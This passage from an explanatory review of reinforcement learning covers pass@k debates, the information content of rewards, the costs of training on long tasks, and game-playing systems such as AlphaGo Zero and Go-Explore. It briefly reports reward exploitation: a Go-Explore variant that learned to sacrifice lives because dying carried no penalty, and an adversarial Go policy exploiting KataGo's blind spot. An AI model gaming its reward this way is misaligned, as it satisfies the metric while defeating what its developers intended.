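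Their own method combines a teacher model with reinforcement learning in three rounds. In each round, the model first attempts every training problem 256 times to find out which ones it solves easily, rarely or never. The teacher then writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the limit of what the model can solve, and the model trains on these solutions. Finally, the model trains with GRPO on problems from a chosen range of difficulty.

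The table gives the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, averaged over the 2024 and 2025 AIME and MATH500.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Curriculum with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

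The curriculum raised the average by 9.8 points, and ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The effect of ordinary GRPO varied widely between models. Llama lost 15 points, while Qwen3-8B gained 14 without any teacher. Qwen3-8B's gain suggests that ordinary GRPO doesn't always narrow what a model can solve.

The scores may not be fully reliable. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem moves a score by 3.3 points. The last model in the table was distilled from a version of DeepSeek-R1, yet before training it solved only 78% of MATH500 with 256 attempts, while the much older Qwen2.5-7B solved 94%. The test may have cut the distilled model's answers short or rejected their format, in which case training could raise its score without improving its mathematics. The paper also gives two figures, 63.9% and 46.1%, for the curriculum-trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 with one attempt.

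Counting newly solved problems can also overstate the gain from training. Added up over the five models, 538 problems were unsolved in 256 attempts before the curriculum, and the trained models solved 226 of these. But a problem with a true success probability of 0.3% goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 46% of the time, so retesting the same model would also turn some failures into successes. The net change is a safer measure because chance also turns some successes into failures. The number of unsolved problems fell from 538 to 350, which is still a substantial improvement.

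It is unclear whether the teacher or the trial and error produced this result. Each model learned from a total of between 60 and 103 teacher solutions, all to training problems, so the teacher didn't supply the answers to the test. But it may have passed on useful habits, because it was instructed to check its work halfway through, consider another method and review its reasoning before answering. A model that copies this behaviour might solve more problems before reinforcement learning begins.

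Separating the two causes would require testing one model trained only on the teacher's solutions and another that followed the curriculum without them. Cai and colleagues compared only the original models, ordinary GRPO and the full method. Their records of the training problems provide limited evidence about the causes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve 113 of 1,948 problems in 256 attempts at the start, 41 after the first round and 45 after the third. Over the same rounds, the number it solved at the first attempt rose from 141 to 1,070 and then to 1,248. So the later rounds made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but didn't increase the number it could solve within 256 attempts, even though the teacher supplied more solutions each time. For Qwen3-8B, however, the number of unsolved problems fell after each round, from 88 to 71, 58 and 48.

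A reasonable guess is that the teacher helped the model occasionally solve problems it had almost never solved before, and that reinforcement learning then made those successes common. If so, reinforcement learning was useful, but it needed the teacher's help to get started.

### Sharpening without training

Some of the gains from reinforcement learning don't require training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found that sampling from a sharpened version of the base model can match reinforcement learning. Sharpening means raising the probability of every complete answer to a power greater than one, then rescaling the probabilities so they sum to one. With a power of 4, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes 81 times as likely. Lowering the temperature is a cruder way to sharpen, because it adjusts the probabilities one token at a time without accounting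 for how likely the possible continuations are.

If sharpening alone matches the trained model, the base model must already have assigned higher probability to good answers than to bad ones, and training mostly widened that gap. This supports Yue and colleagues' view for these tasks. But sharpening makes results worse wherever the base model assigns a wrong answer the higher probability. Reinforcement learning can correct such errors because the verifier supplies information that the base model lacks.

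### Training without losing variety

Several groups have tried to keep the accuracy gains without losing diversity. Orney and colleagues reward sets of answers that are both accurate and diverse. They measure diversity by using a second language model to sort the answers by strategy, then dividing the number of distinct strategies by the number of answers.

The new method's reported gains in pass@k were as high as 20%, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts. Adding to GRPO a simple bonus for unusual answers didn't work nearly as well, and the base model overtook that version too. Under plain GRPO, the number of different strategies among correct answers began to fall after about 200 steps. That number stayed roughly level when the bonus was added and rose steadily under the new method. So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed seems to depend partly on what the trainer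 rewards.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that GRPO gradually eliminates the rare uses of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Their method protects unlikely tokens in failed answers from being eliminated, unless a token is so unlikely that it is probably noise. On Qwen3-14B-Base, it reached an average accuracy of 60.2% on five mathematics tests, compared with 57.4% for GRPO. Rewarding randomness in general lowered the average to 50.4%, so variety helped only when the alternatives made sense.

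*ReLaX* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) encourages variety in the network's internal computations instead of its words. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.5% on six mathematics tests with this method, compared with 34.8% with GRPO. This result and the previous one are average accuracies per attempt. A model can improve on that measure while solving fewer problems overall, so these scores don't show whether the methods prevent the loss at large k.

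Comparisons are also difficult because scores for the same base model vary widely between studies. With one attempt on MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7% in Cai and colleagues' tests, 34.5% in Yue and colleagues' and 64.6% in Zhang and colleagues'. Differences in prompts and sampling settings probably account for most of this variation, since base models often write answers in a form that a verifier can't read. With 256 attempts, the first two groups' scores were close, at 94.1% and 96.2%. Much of the improvement from training at k = 1 may therefore come from formatting answers correctly.

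### What "beyond the base model" can mean

A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so the base model can produce any correct solution of finite length unless the sampling settings exclude it. In that literal sense, no amount of training can take a model beyond its base. Saying that training has done so is useful only for a stated number of attempts, such as 256 or 1,024. For example, suppose training raises the probability of solving a problem in one attempt from one in a million to one in a hundred. The base model could already solve the problem but would be very unlikely to do so in 1,000 attempts, while the trained model almost certainly would.

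On this reading, the findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Yue and colleagues mostly studied problems that the base model already solved at least once, with plain outcome rewards and fairly short training. Under these conditions, the model earned more reward by strengthening known solutions than by searching for new ones. Sun and colleagues chose puzzles that their model had never solved and gave it partial credit at first, and the model mastered them. Cai and colleagues used a teacher for a similar purpose. There is good evidence that ordinary training mostly redistributes probability among answers the base model can already give, but the evidence doesn't support a fixed limit that no training method can pass.

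The number of attempts at which to compare models depends on how they will be used. A mathematician with an automatic proof checker needs only one success and may be willing to run 1,000 attempts, so losing rare solutions makes a model less useful for this purpose. Someone who asks for medical advice has no such checker and will read one answer, so the relevant measure is accuracy at k = 1.

Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. If training raises a model's reliability from 50% to 90% on each of ten independent parts, the model completes the whole task about once in three attempts instead of once in 1,024, even though it has learned no new way to do any part. A change that looks like only a sharpening of existing abilities on short problems can therefore make a long task achievable, and further training can then reinforce the successes on that task.

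These comparisons are only a rough guide to the training of the strongest models. The largest model that Yue and colleagues compared had 32 billion parameters, and their own 450-step run made about 460,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million in DeepSeek's. The comparisons from 2026 used smaller models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues trained a 32B model for 3,000 steps, using about 81,000 hours of processor time, and its accuracy kept improving, but they didn't measure the range of problems it could solve. Companies with leading closed models don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for those models.

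The kind of training may matter as much as the scale. The models in these studies wrote an answer and received a score, but could not try something and respond to the result. Yue and colleagues think training with repeated feedback from an environment could produce experience that the base model would not generate alone. Developers can also train a new model on solutions that an earlier one found, as DeepSeek did when it distilled its large model into smaller ones. Even if the base model limits what a single training run can reach, that limit can change from one model to the next.

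## How much one attempt teaches and what it costs

Whether training on a task is affordable depends on how many attempts it needs, how much the policy can learn from each one, and what each one costs. The last two tend to get worse as tasks get longer. A pass-or-fail result after 12 hours of work holds no more information than one after a few seconds, but it can cost thousands of times as much.

### The information in a pass or a fail

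In information theory, a result carries more information the less likely it was. A result with probability x carries log2(1/x) bits, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. If an attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a success carries about 10 bits and a failure only 0.0014. Failures are far more common, so the average per attempt is

H(p) = p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p)) = 0.0100 + 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits.

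The slope of the average, H, is log2((1 − p)/p), which is zero only at p = 0.5. H therefore peaks there, at 1 bit.

| Success probability | Bits per attempt, at most | Bits per group of 16 attempts, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 7.5 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.081 | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 0.0003 |

A learner needs 20 bits of information to open a hidden combination lock with 20 two-way choices, and a random attempt supplies about 0.00002 bits. At that rate, the learner needs about a million attempts, roughly as many as a blind guesser needs on average.

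### The comparison with next-token prediction

A base model is trained on existing text by predicting each next token and then seeing the real one, so it learns something from every token. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, compares this with reinforcement learning in his essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by Oxford AIGI, the university's AI governance initiative.

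Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model could learn from one token. Once the model knows how common each token is, about 11 bits remain, and the preceding text removes most of those. Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain for most of training. As a rough check, he divides GPT-4's storage capacity, which he puts at 3 × 10^13 bits, by about 10^13 training tokens and gets the same figure.

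For reinforcement learning, Ord starts from DeepSeek's model, which used about 12,000 tokens on a typical AIME problem and about 23,000 in a later version. One pass-or-fail result per answer gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, about 30,000 times less than next-token prediction. He guesses that agents on long tasks output a million tokens per attempt, which puts the ratio in the millions.

Reinforcement learning also takes more time per token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the method doubly inefficient because a model has to generate its answers one token at a time, which is much slower than processing existing text.

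Ord expects reinforcement learning to make models very good at the tasks they train on, but with less of the unplanned improvement on other tasks that came with next-token prediction. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It reports that Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT both improved at mathematics after training on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, but on many other tests one model got better while the other got worse.

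### Why the number of bits can mislead

Ord acknowledges that some bits are more useful than others. It is almost always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, while much of the information in ordinary text concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) makes the general point that information matters to a learner only as a means to reward.

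One way to test this is to limit how much a model can store. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and let training adjust only 13 numbers, totaling 208 bits. Fixed random matrices turned these numbers into small changes throughout the network. Training with GRPO raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K's school-level problems from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to only 83%.

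Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to learn in each kind of training. A worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model also has to fit the irrelevant ones. When the model learns from rewards, helpful features tend to appear in successful answers, and the effects of the others cancel out over many samples.

The GSM8K result probably overstates the gain, because the same untrained model scored 88% in another set of tests in the paper. But the effect also appears on harder problems. Over six mathematics tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% with the whole network trained. So the 13 numbers, which hold 208 bits in total, produced about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole network. This is only possible if the base model can already do most of what the task requires, and nobody could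 teach it a large body of new facts this way.

DeepSeek's run is consistent with this. If each of its 5.3 million attempts gave one pass-or-fail result, the results would total about 660 kilobytes, yet the model's AIME accuracy rose by 62 points.

*SRPO* (2026) discusses distillation methods that give feedback on every token of the model's own answers, and reports that they need 10 to 100 times fewer updates than training with a single final reward. If this advantage depended only on the number of bits of feedback, it would grow in proportion to the length of the answer, and for long answers it would be far larger than reported.

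Partial credit can also increase the information from each attempt. A score with 11 equally likely levels carries about 3.5 bits instead of 1. Ord notes that a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) also points out that running a learned verifier on intermediate steps to get this feedback takes extra computation.

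Trainers can keep p away from zero and one by choosing suitable tasks. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a method that collects more worked solutions for problems the model can't solve, trains the model on them, and starts reinforcement learning on a problem only once the model sometimes solves it. But trainers can't keep p near the middle when they want very high reliability. A model that already succeeds 99% of the time gets only 0.08 bits per attempt, so Ord suggests that training for greater reliability could be slow.

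### The cost of a first success

If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so its expected cost is c/p. The following two invented cases use round prices to illustrate what this means for short and long tasks.

In the short task, a model answers a mathematics problem in 10,000 tokens at $1 per million tokens. Checking the final number costs almost nothing, so an attempt costs one cent. In the long task, an agent spends 12 hours building and testing a prediction program on a machine that costs $10 an hour, so an attempt costs $120.

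| Success probability | First success, short task | First success, 12-hour task | Cost per bit, short task | Cost per bit, 12-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.02 | $240 | $0.01 | $120 |
| 10% | $0.10 | $1,200 | $0.02 | $256 |
| 1% | $1 | $12,000 | $0.12 | $1,490 |
| 0.1% | $10 | $120,000 | $0.88 | $10,500 |

If 0.1% of attempts succeed, a trainer could find a first success on each of 1,000 short problems for $10,000, while a single success on the long task would cost more than $100,000.

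A task twice as long costs twice as much if p stays the same, and much more if p falls with length. Suppose the 12-hour task consists of four three-hour parts, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance of completing all four in one attempt is 0.8%, so the first success costs about $14,800 on average. If a verifier could check each part separately and the agent could continue from a saved result, each part would cost $100 on average, or $400 for the whole task.

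A trainer can also pay an expert for a worked solution instead of searching for a first success. If the expert charges $100 an hour and takes 12 hours, the solution costs $1,200. For the long task in the table, this is cheaper than trial and error whenever p is below 10%. This isn't possible when nobody knows how to do the task, which is when the cost of search matters most.

Training requires far more than one success. A run with as many attempts as DeepSeek's would cost $53,000 on the short task and about $640 million on the long one. A few of the largest companies could consider spending $640 million on an important skill, but the model would learn much less if most of the attempts failed.

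### Returns on more training

Companies can run more attempts by paying for more compute (the calculation that computers carry out). In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord examines how much accuracy the extra compute adds, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One chart plots o1's AIME accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer the questions. Both show compute on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance.

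Using 100 times more compute to answer questions raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because accuracy rose roughly half as fast with training compute, Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more of it. Calculating directly from these figures gives about 4,300 times, so the estimate involves some rounding. A later OpenAI chart fits the estimate well, showing accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

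Ord also compares successive models. o3 was trained with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched o1's performance using a third as many tokens. GPT-5 had the same advantage over o3, but this is weaker evidence because Ord infers GPT-5's training compute from the pattern he is testing.

Ord then argues that scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first because it started from so little. An early tenfold increase might have raised a model's total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for next-token prediction. A chart from the company xAI suggests that reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model already used as much compute as next-token prediction. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. In his original post, Ord expected a further tenfold increase to bring one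 more jump in reasoning ability for little added compute. A month later, in the paper, he allowed for "another jump or two" from increases of 10 or 100 times.

Ord sees these poor returns as consistent with the low information content of rewards. But if every bit took 10,000 times more compute throughout training, the curve on a logarithmic chart would move to the right without becoming less steep. The slope changes only if the compute needed per bit rises as training goes on, which could happen if answers get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates so far, 100 times more compute allows only ten times as many updates.

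Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, replies to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agrees that when a model can already solve a task by using more compute to answer, extra compute is often better used that way. It adds that reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of compute for answering. These include many of the long tasks used by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents.

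Epoch AI mainly objects that Ord reads slopes from very few data points and that outsiders don't know the training details. It also objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis, but this is a weaker objection because Ord's paper reproduces a version with relative figures, which confirm the factor of 100. A more serious point is that better algorithms can make the curve steeper. OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, so the slopes for o1 and o3 may not apply to later models.

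The reply also points out that the cost of answering falls quickly. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. It warns that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, since small models that imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

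Falling prices make attempts cheaper even if p doesn't change. If prices fell by a factor of 5 per year, the $120,000 success in the invented long task would cost $4,800 after two years. That estimate is optimistic for tasks where much of the expense comes from running experiments rather than generating text.

### Curves from controlled training runs

The best public data on returns come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used over 400,000 hours of processor time. They describe a model's pass rate R after an amount of compute C with an S-shaped curve:

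R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R_0 is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling that training approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value for their best method in one comparison, the model has made 1% of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and correctly forecast the pass rate up to 100,000 hours. The test problems were new to the model but came from the same collection as the training problems.

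The ceiling depended on the method. The paper's own recipe, ScaleRL, had a fitted ceiling of 61% and surpassed the other published recipes tested. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, so numerical error had caused part of the apparent limit on what the model could learn. Epoch AI cites the same comparison to show that a better algorithm can more than double the slope.

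Some of the changes gave the model more useful attempts. Leaving out questions on which all attempts had the same result raised the ceiling, as did permanently removing questions once the model solved them in at least 90% of its attempts. However, removing single components from the finished recipe barely changed the ceiling and mostly affected how quickly the model approached it.

Llama-4 Scout, a stronger and much larger starting model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that earlier studies of these curves took the starting model as given, so they missed how its training changes the curves' shape. Extrapolating from one model can therefore underestimate how much the same amount of reinforcement learning would improve a stronger one.

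It can be hard to tell from part of a training curve whether there is a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted both Khatri and colleagues' S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the two often fitted almost equally well. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off in line with the S-curve. Forecasts were good for mathematics but unreliable for programming and planning.

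The choice of measure also affects how predictable progress looks. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents from scratch on Starpilot and Craftax, two games that generate new levels automatically. Average game scores didn't extrapolate well, so the researchers compared agents level by level, counted the higher score as a win, and calculated Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The ratings rose by about 240 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, this means each agent beats one with a tenth of its training compute about four times in five.

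They followed these trends to train a Craftax agent with 100 times more compute than in the runs used to choose its settings, and the agent set a new record of 54.0%. But the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute for part of the Craftax range, and they argue against expecting such laws in every environment. None of these studies shows what happens on tasks where the agent works for hours before it gets a reward.

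### When quick attempts dominate training

Long attempts take time as well as money. DeepSeek made 10,400 updates one after another. If each update had to wait for a new batch of 12-hour attempts, that many updates would take about 14 years, however many machines ran in parallel. Trainers therefore often update the policy while slower attempts are still running, which can bias training towards attempts that finish quickly.

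*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2026) studied this problem on 12 tasks from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The agent, a small model called Qwen2.5-3B, writes a program that trains a prediction model, and its reward depends on how well that model predicts unseen data. Some programs finish in under a second, while others take much longer.

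They explain the bias by counting the samples of each kind of program. If the policy chooses program x with probability π(x) and x takes time t_x to run, a training period of length T produces about π(x) × T/t_x samples of it. Suppose a simple method takes one minute, a better one takes 30, and the policy is equally likely to choose either. The simple method then produces 30 times as many samples and has 30 times the weight in the update, before accounting for any difference in reward.

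On a task of classifying short texts, average running time fell sharply during ordinary training. The agent settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower method scored 0.65.

The correction multiplies each update by the program's running time, so that t_x cancels out. To avoid very large updates, the researchers divide by the average running time in the batch. With the correction, the agent also found slower but better methods, and its best solutions improved by an average of 3.85%. Average running time still fell, partly because many of the good programs were fast.

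The simple calculation assumes that each program gets a share of the machines' time equal to its probability. If every machine instead finished one program before choosing the next, each program's share of the completed samples would eventually match its probability under the policy. Slow programs would still be disadvantaged if they exceeded a time limit, or if the policy had already moved towards faster ones by the time they finished. In that case, weighting by time would be only a rough correction.

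Partial credit made a larger difference. Yang and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model insert up to seven statements into the program that print a message when it completes a stage, such as loading the data or training the model. A program that failed completely received −10, and each printed message added 0.1. A valid submission received its actual score, usually between −1 and 1.

Printing all seven messages without a valid result would earn only −9.3, so there was little to gain by cheating. The best solutions were 22% better on average with partial credit than with ordinary PPO, and some runs without partial credit never produced a valid submission.

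The trained agent also beat a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, on eight of the 12 tasks. Claude worked within a program that let it revise its solutions repeatedly. On a ninth task, Claude never produced a valid submission. The small model's average advantage across the tasks was 22%. Asking the small model to improve an earlier solution in half of the training attempts added about 8%.

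The comparison favours the small model in some ways. The researchers trained a separate copy for each task, usually for one to three days on eight processors, and counted the best of its final 128 solutions. The same grader produced the training rewards and the final scores, so the agent could adapt to that particular test. They also chose only tasks for which the small model could already produce a correctly formatted submission. The results therefore show that reinforcement learning can work with slow and uneven attempts when there is a verifier and the model can already produce something to score, but they don't cover tasks where it can't.

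## Systems that searched very large spaces in games and mathematics

A program learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, even though Go has about 10^170 legal positions. It could learn from its first game, however badly it played, because every game gave it a useful result. The 80-step combination lock has far fewer possibilities, about 10^24 sequences, but a learner that tries them at random fails because it gets no reward to learn from. Many other games and most mathematical problems are more like the lock in this respect, and the programs that mastered them had to get their first rewards by means other than random trial.

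### A reward from the first game

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind. It started with the rules and random moves, and it played both sides of every game. White gets 7.5 extra points because Black moves first, so a draw is impossible. Even two players who place their stones at random will finish the game with a winner and a loser.

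Self-play also keeps the learner's chance of winning near one half, where each result is most informative, because the opponent improves at the same rate. A beginner who played only against a champion would lose every game and learn almost nothing from the results.

In each round, the program only has to find play slightly better than its own. That play becomes the standard for the next round, so the program never has to find champion-level play by chance.

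In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself and ran 1,600 simulated continuations before each move. At about 200 moves per game, that is roughly 10^12 positions, a negligible share of the roughly 10^170 legal positions in Go. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

### How the search concentrates on promising moves

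AlphaGo Zero uses one neural network with two outputs. The first is a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (placing a stone on one of the 361 points, or passing). The second is a value between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win.

Each simulation begins at the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't yet examined. At every position on the way, it takes the move with the highest total of

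Q + c × P × √N_total / (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the positions the search has found after that move, and P is the probability the network gives that move. N is the number of simulations that have taken the move, N_total is the number that have taken any move from that position, and c is a constant. The network scores the new position, and the program includes this score in the averages of all the moves that led there.

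For example, suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position and c is 1. Move A has a probability of 40%, an average value of 0.10 and 60 visits, so its total is 0.10 + 0.4 × 10/61, or about 0.17. Move B has a probability of 5%, an average value of 0.05 and two visits, so its total is about 0.22. The next simulation therefore tries B. An unvisited move with a probability of 0.1% has a total of only 0.01, and the search will probably ignore it.

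After the simulations, the program picks its move according to how often the simulations took each move. When the game ends, training shifts the network's probabilities towards these visit counts and its values towards the final result. The search usually plays better than the network alone, so the network learns to imitate a stronger player, and the next search starts from better probabilities.

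The value output lets the search compare two moves by looking a few steps ahead instead of playing each line to the end, even if the reward is 150 moves away. Positions near the end of the game are probably the easiest to value, because little can still change, and the search can use those values to evaluate earlier positions.

In a version trained for 40 days, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and adding the search raised it to 5,185. With a gap that large, the stronger player wins practically every game.

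DeepMind then applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero still won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. Critics objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a later 1,000-game match under fairer conditions, with 155 wins and 6 losses.

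AlphaZero needs a simulator with the exact rules so that it can try a move and take it back. Most tasks outside games have no such simulator. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero (2020), learned its own model of what each move leads to and still matched AlphaZero at Go. This shows that a program doesn't always need to be given the rules, although MuZero still needed millions of games.

Self-play also covers only the situations that the program's own play produces. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a very strong program trained similarly to AlphaZero. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by setting up an unusual pattern of encircled stones that KataGo misjudged. A program can therefore become stronger than any human while whole regions of the search space remain almost unexplored.

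### Three games that needed more help

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which a character explores the rooms of a pyramid. It has no opponent, so self-play can't supply early wins. To get the first reward, the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, avoid an enemy, and climb a third ladder to reach a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the DQN algorithm with random exploration still scored 0 after 200 million frames, which is over a month of continuous play at normal speed.

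*Go-Explore* (2019) presents a method that can start each attempt from a situation it reached earlier. The program saves a copy of the game in an archive for each new situation it reaches. It then picks a situation from the archive, usually one it has seldom visited, restores the saved game and tries random actions from there. A second phase trains a network on the best routes so that it can repeat them when the game varies slightly.

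To recognise when a situation is new, the program shrinks each screen to a coarse picture, so that nearly identical screens count as the same. Otherwise, almost every screen would look new, and the archive would fill up with near-identical screens from the first room. This is the same difficulty as in the lock with endless observations, where returning to earlier states didn't help.

Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points when it was given only images of the game. When the researchers also gave it simple facts about the game, such as the character's position and room, it averaged 666,474, and its best run scored over 18 million. So how Go-Explore described situations mattered about as much as its ability to return to them.

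In a later paper, *First return, then explore* (2020), the method beat the human record of 1.2 million points. The paper also describes a version that learns to travel back to earlier situations instead of restoring a saved game. That version learned to sacrifice lives, because dying carried no penalty and was often a quick way past a hazard or back to a room's entrance. It tended to reach the treasure room with no lives left, and a bug in the game then stopped it from moving to the next level. The researchers therefore ended each attempt at the first death.

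OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that a game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions, with between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions at each. Even with 8,000 actions per decision, there are about 10^78,000 possible sequences. The program learned by self-play, but a result only every 20,000 decisions would have made it hard to tell which actions had helped, so the developers added smaller rewards for useful events, such as collecting gold or killing an opponent.

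In April 2019, the program beat the reigning world champions. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against members of the public. The developers had simplified the game, for example by allowing only 17 of its 117 characters. OpenAI estimated that the program had played for the equivalent of about 45,000 years, which is around 500 million games. That was possible only because the games ran in parallel on computers. At $120 each, as in the earlier example, they would have cost $60 billion.

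StarCraft II, another war game, has about 10^26 possible actions at each step. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players. It then played against a league of other versions of itself, some of them trained to exploit its weaknesses, and reached a rank above 99.8% of players.

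Self-play also gave AlphaStar plenty of wins and losses as rewards, but good strategies were hard to find. Many require hundreds of coordinated steps before they bring an advantage, and a policy that has never seen such a strategy is unlikely to find it by chance. During training, the researchers kept AlphaStar close to human play and rewarded it for following human build orders. They found that the human data were critical to its performance.

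Later programs have needed less human help on some long tasks. In *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Dreamer to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. A player must first gather wood, make tools, and mine stone and iron. Dreamer earned a point the first time it obtained each of 12 items on the way to a diamond. This gave it early rewards, but the researchers had to know the route to choose the items.

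### Tree search over text

DeepSeek tried the AlphaZero approach when it developed its reasoning model, and *DeepSeek-R1* explains why the company abandoned it. DeepSeek prompted the model to divide its answers into marked steps, which served as the moves. A trained value model guided a tree search towards correct answers. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the process.

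DeepSeek gives two reasons for the failure. First, text has an exponentially larger search space than chess. The developers limited how many continuations the search could try from each step, but then it sometimes got stuck on an answer that was better than similar answers but still wrong. Second, it was hard to train a value model that could judge individual steps. Since the value model guides every step of the search, its mistakes led to poor answers, which then became its training data.

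The second reason is more convincing. Like AlphaGo Zero, a language model rarely tries most of the options open to it, so the number of options matters less than it seems. But AlphaGo Zero's value network trains on millions of positions from games with a definite result, and similar positions come up often, whereas a half-finished solution to a mathematics problem is much harder to score.

DeepSeek cautions that its failure with tree search doesn't prove that the method can't work, and it found that tree search can improve answers when a good value model already exists. *DeepSearch* (2025) later added tree search to the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It reports an average score of 62.95% on mathematics tests, a record at the time for models of that size, and 5.7 times less processor time than longer ordinary training. DeepSeek's result is therefore weak evidence against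 tree search in general, although training a small model on problems with easily checked answers is much easier than training on open-ended tasks.

### Mathematics with an exact checker

AlphaTensor, another DeepMind program, played a single-player game in which the goal was to find a way to multiply two matrices (tables of numbers) using as few ordinary multiplications as possible. Mathematicians have looked for such methods for decades. For two 4×4 matrices, the standard method takes 64 multiplications, and a method from 1969 takes 49.

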